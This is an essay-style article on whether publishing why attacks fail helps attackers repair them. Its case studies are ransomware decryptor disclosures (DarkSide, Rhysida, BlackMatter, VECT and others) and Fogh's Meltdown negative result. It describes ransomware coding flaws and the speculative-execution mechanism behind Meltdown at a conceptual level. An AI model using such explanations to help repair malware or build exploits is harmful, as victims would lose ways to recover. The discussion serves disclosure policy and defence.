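# Whether publishing why attacks fail helps attackers repair them

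## What it means to publish why an attack fails

Security researchers, scientists and government officials often learn that a dangerous method does not work, either by testing it themselves or by studying someone else's failed attempt. They then have to decide how much to tell the public, because explaining the failure may show the people behind the method what to change. This problem comes up with criminal software, processor flaws, code-breaking, attacks on AI models, biological weapons and nuclear secrets.

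Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key. The antivirus firm Bitdefender found a mistake in the ransomware written by a gang called DarkSide and built a decryptor, a tool that recovers the files without payment. Bitdefender announced the tool in January 2021, and the gang declared the mistake repaired the next day, according to ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021).

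The researcher Fabian Wosar had found the same fault a month earlier and was quietly looking for victims to help. He thought Bitdefender should have known better than to announce its decryptor. Ransomware gangs now employ people who can take a decryptor apart and see why it works. Bogdan Botezatu of Bitdefender replied that most victims have no contacts among ransomware specialists, so a tool that nobody advertises will never reach them. Both men have a point, because an announcement that reaches victims also reaches the gang.

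The worry about silence goes well beyond ransomware. Schneier (2004) recalls in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that before researchers routinely published software bugs, companies denied that the bugs existed and did not bother to fix them, while customers bought the products believing them secure. People who do not know about a weakness cannot judge their risk or press anyone to remove it.

### That, where, why, and never

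A diagnosis is a published account of why a particular attack fails, and a repair is a change that makes a failed attack work, or work better. An author can instead disclose that an attack failed, where it failed, or that no version of it can work. Each kind of disclosure, including a diagnosis, leaves a different amount of work for someone trying to repair the attack.

The bare fact of failure usually comes out as a debunking or a negative result. A debunking is a public demonstration that a claimed attack does not work. A negative result is a researcher's report that their own attempt, or a method they tested, did not succeed, such as an uplift study (an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people with a dangerous or related task) that found the model gave no help. Either one alerts attackers who believe their method works, but adds nothing for those who have already watched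 it fail. The ransomware gang believes its encryption is secure, so news that victims are getting their files back is enough to start it looking for the flaw. A report of failure can also deter readers who were about to spend money on the method, and they may spend it on something else.

Publishing where an attack failed shortens the attacker's search for the fault. How much this helps depends on whether the fault is harder to find or to fix. A mistake in a long program can take weeks to find and a minute to correct, so knowing its location saves most of the work. Laboratory staff, however, may know which stage of a process keeps failing and still be unable to make it succeed. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) state the general rule that when a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the pieces that are hardest to discover are the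 most hazardous to publish.

A diagnosis gives more information, but its use to an attacker depends on whether the attacker can change the cause. "The program gave several victims the same key" is close to an instruction. "The group had no one with ten years of laboratory practice" is equally true, but it doesn't help a reader who also lacks such a person. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) distinguishes sufficiency, which is whether a publication contains everything the harmful use requires, from transferability, which is how easily knowledge made for defence can be used for attack. Its example is the design of a detection system, from which an attacker may learn how to avoid detection.

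Which of these things has been disclosed depends on what a capable reader can work out, not on what the author intended. Bitdefender could have released its decryptor without explaining why it worked, and on Wosar's account a competent gang would still have learned the reason from the tool.

An impossibility result proves that a whole class of methods cannot work, whatever anyone changes within the class. It may sometimes be the safest thing to publish. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, notes that such theorems in physics have stopped whole research programmes. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions, and the proof has to state them. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) illustrates this with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of merging voters' rankings into one group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Other theorists treated the conditions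 as open to change, and some escaped the theorem by having voters grade the options instead of ranking them.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing can break a cipher whose key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. American codebreakers still read some Soviet messages from that period because the Soviets had used some keys twice. This did not contradict the theorem, but each of its conditions was a place for an attacker to look for a weakness. An impossibility result therefore rules out repairs within the class of attacks it covers, but may point to the nearest way out of that class. How much it reassures defenders depends on how hard its assumptions are to break in practice.

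### Information hazards

The usual name for the worry about explanation, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, a mistaken diagnosis of why an attack fails is not an information hazard, and it might even waste an attacker's time.

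Several of Bostrom's categories of information hazard apply to failed attacks. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough to guide a well-prepared reader. Most diagnoses are of this kind, because they give the cause in one sentence and leave the reader to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has a huge number of possible ways to do harm, so anyone who singles out the promising ones does part of the adversary's search. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* applies this reasoning to citation and deliberately leaves out references, on the ground that each repetition of a public hazard makes it a little easier to find.

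Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. A researcher who publicly calls a method useless but then refuses to say why may reveal that an attacker could fix the flaw.

Calling a diagnosis of why an attack fails an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm, but did not assess how common or serious those harms are or how they compare with the benefits.

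### Kerckhoffs's principle and whose system it protects

People often bring an old argument against secrecy from computer security into this debate. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". The opposite practice, protecting a system by hiding how it works, is called "security by obscurity".

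Kerckhoffs's principle, that security should not depend on secrecy, is advice to designers about their own systems. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, one of the people who spread the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the early 1990s takes some of the blame for it and explains that it was originally about ciphers whose strength depends on a secret algorithm. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, treats whether to publish as a separate decision and calls the principle "just one half of the decision process".

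Schneier gives two conditions that make publication worthwhile in cryptography. Many people are able and willing to evaluate a published design, and other builders on the same side can learn from its mistakes. Missile guidance fails the second condition because publishing the algorithms would help potential enemies but few friendly builders.

The two conditions can also be applied to a fault in ransomware. Many people can evaluate the software, but the builders who stand to learn from its mistakes are the gang and its competitors. An antivirus firm that publishes the fault therefore helps them in roughly the way academic reviewers help an honest cipher designer. If anyone here should follow Kerckhoffs's principle, it is the gang, because ransomware whose strength rested on its keys alone would be no weaker after someone explained how it worked.

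The usual warning against relying on secrecy also has less force here. A bank that depends on a weakness staying hidden can lose everything when the secret gets out. But if defenders keep quiet about a gang's mistake and the gang later finds it, its future victims are no worse off than if nobody had noticed it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) grant that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder, but argue that the error is relying on it.

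The attacker's mistakes can't always be separated this cleanly from the defender's system, because many attacks fail due to something in the target. If a jailbreak (an input meant to make an AI model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse) does not work, a full explanation has to describe the model's defences as well as the flaw in the input. Kerckhoffs's advice applies to the part about the defences. If publishing one sentence would let attackers through, the defence depended on their not knowing it, and its owner needs to be told.

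Security researchers developed coordinated disclosure as a compromise for handling flaws in a defender's system. They tell those who can fix the flaw first and the public after an agreed delay, whereas full disclosure means telling everyone everything at once. It is hard to see how coordinated disclosure could work for a fault in an attack, since the attacker is the one who can fix it. The remaining option is for the finder to share the fault privately with defenders they trust not to reveal it, as Wosar and his colleagues did. Botezatu objected that attackers learn of unpublicized decryptors anyway, by posing as victims who need help.

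### Whether the attacker would have found it anyway

Botezatu also said that DarkSide might have spotted the fault without Bitdefender, and Wosar agreed that this was possible. The hardest question in any such case is whether the announcement caused the gang to repair its software, because the order of events does not prove that it did. The effect of publication is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter. Park and Park (2026), whose formal model favours openness for defenders' own systems, suggest in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that this difficulty is one reason the field has no rigorous empirical studies of the matter.

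Much of cryptography avoids the question by assuming the worst about attackers. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) points out that cryptographers accept limits on an attacker's computing power but tacitly assume that the attacker will find any program that can break the system. This is sensible caution when designing a cipher, but if it were true of real attackers, explaining why an attack fails wouldn't help them, because they would find a working one anyway. The worry about publishing such explanations makes sense only if attackers have limited skill and time.

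Shevlane and Dafoe call the relevant quantity "counterfactual possession", which is how likely the attacker is to get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers may discover it themselves or hear it from one another. Somebody else may also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore that possibility when deciding whether to publish, and ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow. If every author reasoned that another would publish soon anyway, all of them would publish. The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply the finding but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

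The answer therefore depends on who is reading. Lewis and colleagues observe that if the adversaries are few and highly sophisticated, they probably already know an easy finding or will soon rediscover it, so publishing it adds little risk. If there are many unsophisticated adversaries, publishing even an easy finding can be risky, because many of them would never have discovered it alone.

Publication can also lead a gang to fix its mistake sooner than it otherwise would. If the gang would have noticed the mistake six months later, future victims lose six months in which they might have recovered their data for free. But publication also helps victims who heard of the tool only because somebody advertised it.

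Three kinds of evidence bear on whether publication caused a repair, and timing is the easiest to get. A repair made before publication cannot have resulted from it. A repair made very soon afterwards suggests that publication was the cause, but how strongly depends on how quickly the attacker would have found the fault alone. Suppose the gang would have needed about six months on average, with discovery equally likely on any day. Its chance of finding the fault unaided on the day after the announcement is then roughly 1 in 180. If ransom payments had already dropped and the gang was looking for the reason, with an average wait of a week, the chance is about 1 in 7 and coincidence becomes plausible. The announcement and the repair could also have a common cause. A firm might announce a fault because word of it is already spreading, and the same rumour might have reached the gang.

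An attacker's own statements are better evidence, though they can be self-serving. DarkSide publicly thanked Bitdefender for its help, but a gang has reasons to say such things even if they are false. It may want to embarrass a firm that hurts its business, or to tell new victims that no free tool will save them. Leaked private messages and documents seized by police deserve more trust than a taunt on a website.

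The best evidence is an account by the person who made the repair, describing what they read, what they had tried before and what they changed afterwards. Social scientists who trace causes within single cases have terms for grading such evidence. A contribution to *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) distinguishes tests that an explanation must pass to remain viable from tests that strongly support it if it passes. Timing is mostly a test of the first kind. A detailed account of the work is closer to what BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, calls a "smoking gun", which strongly supports one explanation without ruling out the others. Even someone who says "I started from this article" might have found the repair without it a month later.

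These accounts come from an unrepresentative group, because academic researchers routinely cite the work they build on, while criminals and weapons programmes mostly do not. The cases with the clearest proof that a diagnosis led to a repair therefore tend to be ones where the repairer meant no harm. Cases where keeping a fault quiet worked are even harder to document, because the people who kept it quiet usually have a reason to continue.

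## Ransomware: announcing that victims can recover their files

People who keep the faults in attacks secret usually say nothing about them later, but ransomware is a partial exception. Once a gang has repaired its software, secrecy no longer serves a purpose, so the people who kept the fault secret often disclose what they knew. This makes it possible to compare dated cases of publication and silence.

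### How a coding mistake undoes the encryption

A typical ransomware program encrypts the victim's files with keys it generates during the attack. It then encrypts those keys with a public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt, and only the gang holds the matching private key that can decrypt them. The ciphers are the same ones that protect credit card numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to break them. If the programmer gets all of this right, the victim needs either a backup or the gang's help to recover the files.

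Researchers who recover files look for mistakes in how the gang used the cipher. *Great crypto failures* (2017), a conference paper on cryptographic mistakes in malicious software, covers Linux.Encoder, whose keys were guessable. One version of DMA Locker used the same key for everybody, so the first victim to pay could unlock all the others' files, according to PortSwigger's *I’m (not) with stupid*. Mistakes like these may be confined to a few lines of code, so a published diagnosis can save a gang most of the work of fixing them.

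A decryptor can unlock a victim's files, but it can't stop a gang from publishing stolen data. Since 2019, many gangs have copied their victims' data before locking it and threatened to publish it, so some victims who could recover all their files may still pay.

### CryptoDefense

CryptoDefense appeared in late February 2014 and demanded $500 from each victim. Its author had accidentally left the unlocking key on the victim's computer. The antivirus company Emsisoft noticed this in late March and had a working decryptor within a day, according to Emsisoft's *CryptoDefense*. Its staff searched support forums for victims, posted notices inviting others to write in, and gave the tool to volunteers they trusted. After about five days, the ransomware's author worked out who was helping his victims, and Emsisoft's contact address received more than 30,000 emails within a few hours. He still did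 not have the tool or know how it worked.

On 31 March Symantec, a much larger antivirus company, published a blog post explaining that the decryption key stayed on the infected computer. Emsisoft reports that the ransomware's author began spreading a corrected version about 24 hours later. By then at least 450 victims had asked Emsisoft for help, and it had unlocked at least 350 computers.

Symantec published its post without a decryptor. A skilled technician could have used the information to recover a victim's files, but most victims needed a program to do it for them. CryptoDefense's developer needed only the explanation to fix the flaw, so even someone who favours openness might think the post did more harm than good.

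It is less clear how much time the post saved him. Sarah White, who worked on ransomware with Wosar, told PortSwigger that the authors "would have never known" about the mistake without it. That seems to conflict with Emsisoft's own account, in which the author already knew that victims were getting their files back and was angry about it, so he would have gone over his code sooner or later. But he had apparently been aware of the problem for only a few days when Symantec published, and he repaired it within a day. Symantec probably cut short a search that would have succeeded eventually, but nobody can say how much longer it would have taken.

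The dollar figures cited in this case also need careful reading. Emsisoft's estimate that it reduced the ransomware author's potential income by at least $175,000 assumes that the owners of all 350 computers would have paid $500. Symantec estimated from public Bitcoin records that the gang had earned just over $34,000 in its first month, from about 70 payments, so most victims were evidently not paying. ProPublica notes that the corrected program, renamed CryptoWall, went on to make $325 million. Blaming the blog post for all of that assumes that the author would otherwise have gone years without finding a mistake he had reason to look for.

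The gang behind the TeslaCrypt ransomware fixed a flaw in it without help from a published explanation. Volunteers connected with the help site BleepingComputer had been quietly using the flaw to unlock victims' files, and they kept it secret so that the gang would not learn of it. Version 3.0 corrected the flaw in January 2016, and BleepingComputer explained it publicly only after that.

### DarkSide and the Colonial Pipeline

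The dates are more certain for DarkSide, the gang that thanked Bitdefender for its help. DarkSide seems to have started giving several victims the same key in November 2020, when it began supplying its software to partners who carried out the attacks. Emsisoft's *Hitting the BlackMatter gang where it hurts* dates the discovery of this mistake to 12 December 2020 and its repair to 12 January 2021, the day after Bitdefender announced its tool. The gang said the mistake affected up to 40% of its keys.

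Wosar and his colleague Michael Gillespie had barely begun to use their discovery. The gang had mostly stopped attacking over Christmas, and the two men expected to help dozens of victims when the attacks resumed. DarkSide taunted Bitdefender for releasing the decryptor at "the wrong time", since few attacks were under way. The criticism was fair, because a public tool helps most when many people are already locked out, and in early January the gang had yet to attack most of its victims.

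Bitdefender told ProPublica that it had not known of the earlier discovery. It had helped more than a dozen DarkSide victims directly and believed that many others had used the tool on their own. Wosar tried the tool on sample files and found that it damaged them. Botezatu, who had defended the release as a way to reach victims who had no specialist contacts, answered that Bitdefender had tested the tool exhaustively and that it checks whether each recovered file is valid. If Wosar was right, even the count of a dozen or so rescues may be too high, but no independent party seems to have settled the question.

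The more serious charge concerns the Colonial Pipeline, which carries 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States. A DarkSide partner attacked the company on 7 May 2021 (Sophos, *BlackMatter ransomware emerges from the shadow of DarkSide*). Colonial shut the pipeline down, thousands of petrol stations closed, and the company paid $4.4 million for a decryption key. ProPublica suggests that without Bitdefender's announcement Colonial "might have quietly restored its system" using the private tool.

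For that to have happened, DarkSide would have had to overlook its mistake for another 116 days. Wosar and Gillespie both acknowledged that it could have learned of the mistake by reading the emails of victims they had helped. Colonial's key would also have had to be one of the shared ones, and the locked machines would have had to run Windows, since the mistake did not affect Linux. Somebody would also have had to reach the company before it paid, and it paid quickly.

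A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a gang is equally likely to find a secret flaw in any month. If such flaws last two months on average, this one would have had about a 15% chance of surviving until 7 May. If they last nine months, the chance would have been about 65%. Multiplying by 40%, the gang's own upper figure for shared keys, gives Colonial a 6% to 26% chance of having a recoverable key. The averages are guesses, and the proportion of shared keys could have changed by May. Still, Colonial would probably have been in the same trouble if Bitdefender had kept quiet. The better case against the announcement rests on the lesser-known companies that DarkSide attacked in January and February, when the flaw was more likely to have survived.

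### BlackMatter and Black Basta

DarkSide shut down a week after the Colonial attack. In late July a new gang called BlackMatter appeared, and Emsisoft found its first program almost identical to DarkSide's last. BlackMatter soon changed its software in a way that again allowed victims to recover their files. Emsisoft told police forces, national cybersecurity teams and selected companies, and they looked for victims who had not yet paid.

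According to The Record's *Free decrypter announced for past BlackMatter ransomware victims*, the tool works on files locked between mid-July and late September 2021. The gang then fixed the flaw in its ransomware before anyone had explained it publicly. Emsisoft described these events in October, and says that it and its partners had helped victims avoid tens of millions of dollars in ransom demands.

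The private effort also ran into trouble in September, when somebody leaked a BlackMatter ransom note that linked to the gang's private chat with the victim. Twitter users joined the chat to insult the gang, which then restricted access to its negotiation site. Emsisoft had been using such access to identify victims, so it suddenly lost one of its best ways of reaching them. It admits that it never contacted some victims, and that some may have paid ransoms unnecessarily.

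Private help also involves some commercial interest. *BlackMatter ransomware victims quietly helped using secret decryptor* quotes Wosar as saying that Emsisoft usually charges a fee in the middle four figures, and that it generally waives the fee or makes another arrangement for victims who cannot pay. The fee is tiny compared with a ransom demand of several million dollars, but a victim first has to find Emsisoft or be found by it.

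When Emsisoft described the BlackMatter operation, it also disclosed that it had found flaws in about a dozen other active ransomware families, without naming them. This gave victims of any gang a reason to ask the police whether their files might be recoverable, while each gang learned only that its software might be among the dozen. A gang could have reviewed its code in response, but it would not have known what to look for or whether there was a flaw to find.

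Black Basta took much longer to correct its mistake, which was reusing the same encryption keystream within a file. The German security company SRLabs shared a recovery method with victims, police and companies that respond to attacks. SRLabs' *Black Basta Buster* (2024) reports that the method works on files encrypted between November 2022 and December 2023, and that the company presented it at a hacker conference in Hamburg only after the gang had changed its encryption.

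Older versions of Black Basta did not contain the mistake. SRLabs suspects that the programmers introduced it while rewriting the program for a different cipher. They may also have removed it by accident in another rewrite, without learning that anyone was recovering files. If so, how long a secret recovery method keeps working may depend partly on how often a gang rewrites its code.

### Rhysida

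Rhysida began its attacks in May 2023 and later hit hospitals, schools and the British Library. It generated its encryption keys predictably. Wosar found this flaw in May, and the French government's cybersecurity team circulated a private paper about it in June. The antivirus company Avast began covertly helping victims in August. When Avast published a technical analysis of Rhysida that October, it deliberately left out the flaw, as Avast (2024) later disclosed.

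The fault in the Rhysida ransomware became public in February 2024, when researchers from Kookmin University in Seoul and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published *A Method for Decrypting Data Infected with Rhysida Ransomware* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024). The paper explains the fault in full and describes how to recover the files, and the agency distributed a free tool. The researchers believed they were the first to decrypt Rhysida, because the three groups that had done so earlier had told only people they trusted. Much the same team had already recovered 95% of the master key for another gang's software, in *A Method for Decrypting Data Infected with Hive Ransomware* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

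In The Hacker News' *Rhysida Ransomware Cracked* (2024), Wosar complained that the Koreans had chosen to publish, "alerting Rhysida about their problem". He estimated in SC Media's *Rhysida ransomware decryptor publicly released* that his team had restored hundreds of systems and probably prevented roughly 100 million (presumably dollars) in ransom payments. Avast said its own tool had recovered hundreds of thousands of files and some large server networks.

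The helpers reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show what proportion of victims received help. A single hospital can have hundreds of systems. In *Rhysida ransomware secretly decrypted nine months ago*, Cimpanu (2024) counts more than 80 victims over those nine months and concludes that secret decryptors "may not have the biggest impact". We can't tell whether this is too pessimistic without knowing how many of those victims recovered their files.

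In IT Brew's *Korean researchers crack open Rhysida ransomware, release decryption tool*, Giyoon Kim, one of the Korean researchers, explained why they published their tool. He said some victims cannot contact the attacker and may need their files immediately, and a team that can help them should make its tool public. He also thought the gang would need some effort to repair its key generation, and that publishing a recovery method should be treated as a separate issue from attackers discovering their own weakness.

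The point about victims in immediate need, which is essentially Botezatu's, is a good one. The other two are weaker. Kim himself described the fault as a common programming mistake, and Wosar called the repair trivial and predicted it within a couple of days. It is also hard to separate the recovery method from the weakness when the paper explains both. The Korean researchers could have released the tool without the paper, and the gang would then at least have had to take the tool apart to find the fault.

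Wosar told SC Media that the flaw was also present in Rhysida's version for ESXi, a system companies use to run many virtual computers on one machine. The Korean tool did not work on that version. The release therefore gave the gang an explanation that applied to both versions without helping victims of the ESXi version.

Whether Rhysida acted on the disclosure is less certain than either side suggests. Cimpanu expected the gang to fix the flaw, because gangs had always fixed such bugs, but thought it would take a few weeks to find out. Nobody seems to have published a date for a fix. The case clearly shows that a flaw can stay useful for nine months while it is kept private, but the effect of publishing it is much less clear.

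### DoNex and the choice of when to publish

The flaw in the DoNex ransomware became public when disclosure could do little harm. Avast found the flaw and began giving victims a decryptor in March 2024, with help from police. According to SC Media, a talk at the Recon security conference on 30 June described how the Dutch police had broken the same encryption, and Avast then released its tool to everyone. Avast's *Decrypted* reports that the company had seen no new samples since April. The flaw also affected earlier versions under other names, the oldest from April 2022, so it had apparently gone uncorrected for about two years. For most of that time, nobody is known to have used it to help victims, so the gang would have had few clues that it existed.

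Researchers also held back the FunkSec decryptor. 10alert's *FunkSec Ransomware Decryptor* reports that they released it only after the gang, which had claimed 172 victims, went dormant.

Avast's research director, Jakub Křoustek, told SC Media that whether the company publicizes a decryptor depends on how active the ransomware is and whom it attacks. Large companies are more likely than home users to know the private channels. Wosar adds that a decryptor built on keys leaked from the gang is safer to publish than one that exploits a mistake in the ransomware, because the gang can fix the mistake in its next version but cannot take back the keys.

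Security companies still release decryptors publicly. *Хакеры требуют деньги, F6 возвращает файлы бесплатно* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the Russian security company F6 released a free decryptor for HScript on 1 December 2026, less than a month after that ransomware appeared. If the tool depends on a mistake in the ransomware, F6 announced it at the stage when an announcement is hardest to justify, because nearly all of a new gang's victims may be still to come.

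### How long must the secret last?

Wosar and Botezatu disagree partly about numbers, and an example with invented figures helps show which ones matter. Suppose a gang has 30 existing victims and adds 20 a month. Private helpers reach 40% of victims. A public tool would reach 90%, but the gang repairs its software as soon as the tool appears, so the tool doesn't help later victims.

Publishing then helps 0.9 × 30 = 27 victims. If the flaw lasts m months in secret, private help reaches

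0.4 × (30 + 20m) = 12 + 8m

victims. The two are equal when 8m = 15, so privacy helps more people if the flaw would last longer than about 1.9 months.

More generally, let N be the number of existing victims, r the number of new ones each month, p the proportion a public tool reaches and q the proportion private helpers reach. The break-even time in months is N(p − q) / (qr). It is longer when more people are already waiting for help and shorter when the gang attacks new victims faster. If the gang has stopped attacking, r is zero and no length of secrecy makes up for the people whom private helpers miss, which is why Avast had little reason to stay quiet about DoNex. For a new gang with 5 existing victims instead of 30, secrecy helps more people after nine or ten days.

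The result depends heavily on q, which nobody publishes. If private helpers reached only 20% of victims, the flaw would have to last more than five months. If they reached 60%, three weeks would be enough. Wosar and Botezatu could agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions because one is thinking of a large company with a good lawyer and the other of a dentist with a locked computer.

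The cases give some idea of how long flaws last:

| Ransomware | When the flaw was usable | How that period ended |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoDefense | Late February to about 1 April 2014 | Repair a day after Symantec's post |
| DarkSide | About November 2020 to 12 January 2021 | Repair a day after Bitdefender's announcement |
| BlackMatter | Mid-July to late September 2021 | Repair without publication |
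| DoNex and its earlier versions | April 2022 to April 2024 | New samples stopped appearing |
| Black Basta | November 2022 to early December 2023 | Repair without publication |
| Rhysida | May 2023 to at least February 2024 | Korean paper, with no dated repair |

The period that matters for the decision starts when a researcher finds the flaw, which may be long after the gang introduced it. Emsisoft first obtained BlackMatter's program on 31 July 2021, so Emsisoft's secret lasted two months at most, close to the invented break-even point. Wosar's knowledge of Rhysida stayed useful for about nine months, well past that point. These are only a few cases, and people may be more willing to write about secrets that lasted. Flaws that a gang fixed within a week probably went unreported, and some of the longest-kept secrets may not have been disclosed yet.

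The gangs behind CryptoDefense and DarkSide repaired their software at once, but not every criminal does. In *Dual-Use Research In Ransomware Attacks*, Genç and Lenzini discuss HiddenTear, a ransomware program that the Turkish programmer Utku Şen published in 2015. Three months later, Şen explained how to break its encryption and said he had meant it partly as a trap for inexperienced criminals. Some of those who copied the program replaced the weak part, and Şen eventually called the experiment a failure. But one of the 21 working ransomware samples that Genç and Lenzini examined around 2019, called Tiggre, still had the original weakness, so its author had either not read Şen's explanation or not understood it.

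Wosar says that in the early days of ransomware, when gangs asked for a few hundred dollars, they often couldn't tell how researchers had broken their code unless somebody pointed out the flaw. In the invented example, if the gang took a month to react, the public tool would reach 45 victims, and a secret tool would have to stay secret for more than four months to help more.

The time between publication and repair is often unknown. *Decrypting Encrypted files from Akira Ransomware (Linux/ESXI variant 2024)* (2025) describes how a programmer recovered one company's files and includes the full source code. According to a later note on the same page, a new version of Akira resists the method. The note gives no date for the new version and no evidence that the gang had read the page.

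The example also leaves out a benefit of secrecy. Private helpers can publish after the gang repairs its ransomware, as Emsisoft and SRLabs did, and victims who kept their locked files can then recover them. Silence delays recovery for those victims, though some will have paid or rebuilt their systems by then. Suppose late recovery is worth half as much as prompt recovery, and the eventual public tool reaches the same 90%. Private help followed by publication then overtakes immediate publication after about 0.6 months. Anyone who recommends immediate release has to argue that many victims cannot wait. A hospital without its patient records cannot, though a household that has lost its photographs may be able to.

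### VECT: files that nobody can unlock

This arithmetic applies only if the files can be recovered. VECT, a ransomware operation that appeared in December 2025, made a mistake that helps neither side. Its program discards information needed to unlock any file larger than 128 kilobytes, which includes most files a business would care about. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026), published on 28 April, found the same fault in the Windows, Linux and ESXi versions. Paying the ransom does not get those files back, because the gang cannot unlock them either.

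Here the public needed to know that the attack had failed as extortion. Check Point's *VECT ransomware why paying won't get your files back* advises victims not to pay, which helps only those who hear it before paying. Warning people privately would have worked badly, because VECT had offered its software to every registered member of a large criminal forum and nobody could predict whom they would attack. Victims could also easily have concluded that paying would work, because the gang's ransom note offers to unlock up to four small files as proof, and small files are the only ones it can restore.

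Check Point could have warned victims that paying was useless and left out where in the program the mistake lay. It published those details too, and acknowledged that the gang could correct the fault in a future version. Publishing them had some value, because a company about to give up on its data will want confirmation from more than one firm, and other analysts need the details to check the claim. Several analysts had already misidentified the cipher that VECT used, apparently because they trusted the gang's advertisement.

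The gang was also likely to hear about the fault from victims who paid. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* reports VECT's claim that it attacked 154 organisations and received "tens of successful payments" within two months. If that were true, many of those who paid would have complained that their files did not open. The claim may well be false, since Check Point found only two victims on the gang's website in April. But any gang that collects ransoms and hands over a decryptor that does not work will find out fairly soon.

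In the other cases, a repair took away victims' chance to recover their files for free. If VECT fixed its program, however, victims who paid could get their data back, which would spare some of them a permanent loss but also make the gang's business more profitable.

It is unclear whether VECT has done so. Check Point found the fault in every version it examined, including one older than the 2.0 release of February 2026. VPNCentral's *VECT 2.0 ransomware can damage files its own decryptor may not restore* describes a later analysis of a version 2.0 sample by the security company Morphisec, which also found files damaged beyond recovery. Those findings do not rule out a corrected version released since.

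## Meltdown: a published failure that others turned into a working attack

The ransomware gangs never described in any detail how they found their mistakes, so anyone judging the effect of publication has to rely mostly on dates. The researchers who completed the Meltdown attack, however, later told reporters what they had read and when. One started directly from a published account of a failed attempt, but by then someone else had already found and reported the flaw.

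### What the flaw was

Meltdown was a flaw in most Intel processors built since 2010, and in a few others, that let an ordinary program read memory it had no permission to read. The kernel, the core of an operating system, keeps its data in protected memory. On most systems, this protected memory also gives access to nearly everything else in the machine's memory, including other users' passwords.

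The processor checks permission whenever a program asks for data. The check takes time, and the affected processors used that time to fetch the data anyway and start on the program's next steps. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the check failed, the processor discarded the results before the program received them. But the discarded steps could leave a trace in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. A program could detect that trace by timing how quickly each item arrived, and from it work out what the protected memory held.

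Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Meltdown*, read protected memory at about 500 kilobytes a second and recovered passwords stored in a web browser. Some cloud companies ran many customers' programs on one shared kernel, which let one customer read another's data. Cyberus Technology's *Meltdown* attributes the flaw to how the processor's parts worked together rather than to any single part. That may help explain why the engineers who designed the parts missed it.

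Researchers announced a related flaw, Spectre, on the same day. An attacker can use Spectre to make another program leak data that the program is allowed to read.

### Fogh's negative result

Anders Fogh analysed malicious software for the German security company G Data and studied processors mostly in his spare time. On 28 July 2017 he published *Negative Result*, a blog post about an attempt to read kernel memory from an ordinary program. Fogh (2017) argued from published descriptions of Intel's designs that the processor's permission check might not always prevent this, although most researchers would have thought it did.

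Fogh thought the attack depended on four conditions. The processor had to keep working after the forbidden read and run the later steps before cancelling them. Those steps had to leave a trace in the cache and receive the forbidden data. He couldn't test the first three conditions separately, but an experiment on one Intel processor showed that all three held. The fourth seemed to fail, because when he tried to read a known value from protected memory, the later steps behaved as if the value were zero. He concluded that Intel's processors probably blanked the data when a program had no right to it.

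This diagnosis narrowed the failure down to one condition out of four. Fogh also stressed what had worked. The processor continued past a forbidden read, and its discarded work could be observed from outside, which he called "truly bad news". He headed this part "Pandora's box", which also alluded to unfinished work on what became Spectre. He left that work out because he wanted to check it first.

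Fogh's explanation of the failure was probably wrong, or at least incomplete. Lipp and colleagues saw the same zeros, but only some of the time. The forbidden read was a race that the attacker often lost, and Lipp and colleagues were not sure exactly why losing produced a zero. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) attributed his negative result to oversimplifying the experiment.

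So the post's explanation of the failure was less dangerous than its two positive findings, which were true and helpful to an attacker. A reader who believed that Intel blanked the data would have had good reason to give up. An editor who cut the explanation to make the post safer would have left in the findings that helped attackers.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, published its own account of Meltdown the following January. Horn (2018) opened the part on Meltdown with "Basically, read Anders Fogh's blogpost" and then added a few corrections. Fogh's post described a failed attempt, but the attempt was close enough to the real attack that Horn could use the post to explain it.

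### From the post to a working attack

According to the Taipei Times, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer, spent part of an evening in Dresden in late November 2017 trying to make sense of Fogh's post with friends. He then went home and had working code by two in the morning. He told Werner Haas, his colleague at the security company Cyberus Technology, and they reported the flaw to Intel in early December.

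Prescher named the post as his starting point, which is much better evidence than a date, and he had no obvious reason to credit somebody else. He also seems to fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the finding but perhaps not to make it. The post may have reduced months of work to one night. Yet nobody else is known to have repeated the experiment successfully in the four months the post had been online.

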